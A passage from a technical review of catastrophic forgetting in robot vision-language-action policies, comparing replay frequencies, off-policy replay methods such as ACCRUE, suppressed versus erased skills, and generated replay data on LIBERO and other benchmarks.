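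A frequency of 50% gave the highest BWT but not the best result. Scores can't exceed 100, so an average later gain of 8.7 points means that the first four tasks averaged at most 91.3 right after training, compared with about 96 at a frequency of 20%. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in teaching a VLA to recover from its mistakes. Training only on the recovery demonstrations caused catastrophic forgetting, while mixing in old data or using elastic weight consolidation required balancing retention against learning from the new data.

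The frequency results are compatible with those of Ziyang Chen and colleagues, who gained nothing from more frequent replay, because the two tested different ranges. Chen and colleagues raised the buffer's share from a half to two-thirds, while the improvement here came between 5% and 20%. When replay is rare, the new task's gradients outweigh those from the stored examples. Once replay is frequent enough that the policy fits the stored examples throughout training, only more varied examples can help.

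The right replay frequency also depends on the tasks. When Zhu and colleagues alternated single-arm and two-arm tasks in a sequence of ten, replaying 20% of the time no longer protected the two-arm skills. They suggest that training on one arm suppresses the outputs for the other. Raising the frequency to 30% and drawing two-arm examples twice as often brought BWT to −2.7, and new tasks still scored 8.7 points above their single-task baselines.

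### Whether simulated tests underestimate forgetting

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests make VLAs look too resistant to forgetting. They object that the tasks are similar and may appear in the pretraining data, and they also object to how researchers normalise actions. A policy outputs numbers on a fixed scale, say from −1 to 1, and software converts them into movements. If the engineer uses data from all ten tasks to set this conversion before training on the first, the policy benefits from information about tasks a real robot wouldn't have encountered yet.

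Changing the scale for each task also causes problems, because the same weights then have to produce outputs on different scales. If 1 means 10 cm in the mug task and 20 cm in the drawer task, an output of 0.5 moves the gripper 5 cm in one and 10 cm in the other. On the real robots, keeping the first task's scale throughout worked better than giving each task its own, but this requires a first task with a wide enough range of movement.

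The objection about pretraining data is serious, but it can't explain all of the LIBERO results. A version of π0 that had not been pretrained on robot demonstrations still forgot almost nothing with a 20% buffer. The objection is harder to dismiss for smaller buffers, where robot pretraining made more of a difference.

Forgetting in simulation and on real robots largely agrees when policies trained with and without replay are compared separately, although Zhu and colleagues write that VLAs forget more on real data than earlier simulations had suggested. Without replay, GR00T's NBT of 0.752 on LIBERO-Object amounts to a loss of 75 percentage points, close to the 69 and 81 points lost on the real robots, though the measures differ slightly. With replay, forgetting was close to zero both in simulation and on the real robots.

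### Replay in off-policy reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a stored movement remains a correct answer. But off-policy reinforcement learning uses a network's scores to choose which stored movements to reinforce, and those scores can become wrong.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ACCRUE* with assembly tasks such as inserting pegs and threading nuts. A VLA proposes a movement, a small network called the actor adjusts it, and another called the critic scores the result, as Q does in QT-Opt. The actor and critic carry over from one task to the next. The researchers fine-tuned the VLA at each stage on every demonstration so far, so most of the forgetting should occur in the actor.

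With ordinary replay, the actor and the critic both continue reinforcement learning on a sample of old attempts. ACCRUE instead trains the critic only on the new task, and trains the actor to reproduce the movements it would have made at the end of the previous task in situations stored from old attempts. This resembles the cloning losses on stored states in the robot and NetHack experiments. The table gives results for three tasks in the simulated benchmark FORGE and for sequences of five tasks in another, AutoMate.

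| | FORGE: NBT | Final success | AutoMate: NBT | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.427 | 68.5% | 0.178 | 76.5% |
| Ordinary replay | 0.518 | 62.6% | 0.167 | 77.9% |
| ACCRUE | 0.065 | 91.7% | 0.047 | 86.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' on-policy recipe | 0.038 | 59.4% | 0.016 | 73.0% |

On FORGE, ordinary replay was worse than no replay. Kim and colleagues explain that a critic trained mostly on the new task poorly estimates the value of movements in old tasks, so replay pushes the actor towards movements whose value the critic overestimates. This is the same weakness of offline value learning described earlier, but here it damages old skills. The on-policy recipe caused the least forgetting, but the policy also learned much less from the same number of attempts.

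Nearly all of ACCRUE's advantage seems to come from how it trains the actor. On one order of the FORGE tasks, NBT was 0.339 with ordinary replay and 0.028 with ACCRUE. When ACCRUE's critic was also trained on old attempts, NBT was 0.037. The researchers also report 0.040 for standard ACCRUE with apparently identical settings, so the difference between 0.028 and 0.037 is within the noise.

ACCRUE needs to store few old attempts. NBT was 0.107 with ten stored attempts per task, 0.040 with 100 and 0.043 with 200. On real robots, with 20 stored attempts per task, every old task still succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials. Later tasks took 31% to 68.5% less robot time than with newly initialised networks. However, these results rely on keeping every demonstration for the VLA. When the researchers kept only 5% of the old demonstrations in simulation, final success fell from 96% to 89%.

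### Erased or only suppressed

A policy that fails at an old task may still have much of the skill in its weights. The robot that moved the orange towards the bowl could evidently still pick up and carry oranges, but it had lost the link between the instruction and the goal.

Huihan Liu and colleagues tested this by retraining policies on tasks they had forgotten. In the four LIBERO suites, π0 needed 6% to 11% of the updates it had originally taken to regain its best earlier success. The small transformer needed 33% on LIBERO-Goal and 136% to 187% on the other three suites.

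Fast relearning shows that the weights still make the old task easier to learn, but not that the skill itself survived, because the retraining used the task's entire dataset and π0 may have become quick at learning any LIBERO task. The comparison with the first round reduces the second concern, since π0 had usually trained on other LIBERO tasks by then. A better control would be to train the same weights on a similar task that the policy had never learned.

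Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates. After they retrained it on the questions about half of the original people, it correctly answered about 96% of the questions about the other half.

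One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the model couldn't have worked out those answers from the retraining data, and the facts must still have been in its weights. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to the model losing its ability to apply stored facts to the questions.

The same test is less conclusive for a robot. If the arm practises with half of the old mugs and can then pick up the other half, it may have generalised from the first half instead of remembering the second. A more informative test would be to retrain it on mugs and see whether its skill with the stove also returns, although some of that recovery could be generalisation too.

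Huihan Liu and colleagues also tried to find which layers of π0 cause forgetting. They combined the vision and language layers from one stage of training with the action layers from the next, and the other way round. Newer vision and language layers reduced performance on old tasks more than newer action layers did. But freezing the vision and language layers didn't prevent forgetting in GR00T, which still had an NBT of 0.75 without replay. The combined models may also have performed worse because layers from different stages work badly together.

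A suppressed skill is as useless to the robot's user as an erased one until an engineer retrains it, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. If the skill is still in the weights, a few old examples may be enough to keep it accessible, which could be why small buffers work so well for pretrained policies. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, replaying 20% of the old data kept accuracy at 77%, and replaying 50% raised it only to 81%. Freezing the lower layers without replaying any old data kept accuracy at 44%.

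### When the old data are gone

Companies often release a pretrained model without its training data. A language model can partly make up for this by generating text to replay. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that begins a text, and it generated passages resembling its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with a penalty on KL(base‖new) measured on those passages. The penalty almost entirely eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge.

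How the model trains on replacement text also matters. When the researchers used text from another model's pretraining data, the KL penalty worked equally well, but training the model to predict this text caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Predicting unfamiliar text teaches the model something new, whereas the KL penalty only preserves its existing predictions.

Generated text is less reliable for preserving particular facts. Zheng and colleagues had their model generate old questions and answers, and replaying these raised accuracy only from 11% to 19%. After they removed samples that were malformed, duplicated or didn't match the real data, fewer than a fifth remained. If a generated answer contains an error, such as a wrong birthday, replaying it teaches the model that error.

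Generated replay data for robots must include images as well as actions, and world action models can produce both. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) gave such a model an old instruction and images from the new task, then fed each predicted image back in until it had generated a whole demonstration. They generated ten demonstrations per old task. The table gives the percentage of each task's original success that the policy lost, averaged over tasks and later stages.

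| Replay data | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Imagined demonstrations | 26.1 | 44.9 | 17.6 |
| Earlier policies' attempts in the simulator | 3.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Stored human demonstrations | 4.8 | 7.2 | −0.3 |

Imagined demonstrations prevented more than half of the forgetting but were clearly worse than real ones. The generated images get worse over long sequences, and the predicted movements don't always match them. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) tries to correct such sequences without training another model. *Dream to Remember* (2026) stores the first images of each old task and uses a separate, frozen world model to generate the rest. It reports that a world model too inaccurate for improving a policy can still be accurate enough for rehearsal.

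Ziyang Chen and colleagues' method of pairing new images with old instructions also works without stored demonstrations, but less well than replay. On LIBERO-Goal, it raised final success from 8.8% to 21.6%, whereas replaying 100 stored frames per task achieved 44.0%.

Replaying the earlier policies' own attempts worked almost as well as replaying human demonstrations on two of the three suites. Govind and colleagues consider collecting these attempts impractical on real robots, because someone has to set up every old task again. A kitchen robot that still handles mugs every day could save its successful attempts before the next round of fine-tuning. That would protect the skills it uses, but not pretrained skills it hasn't needed yet in that kitchen.
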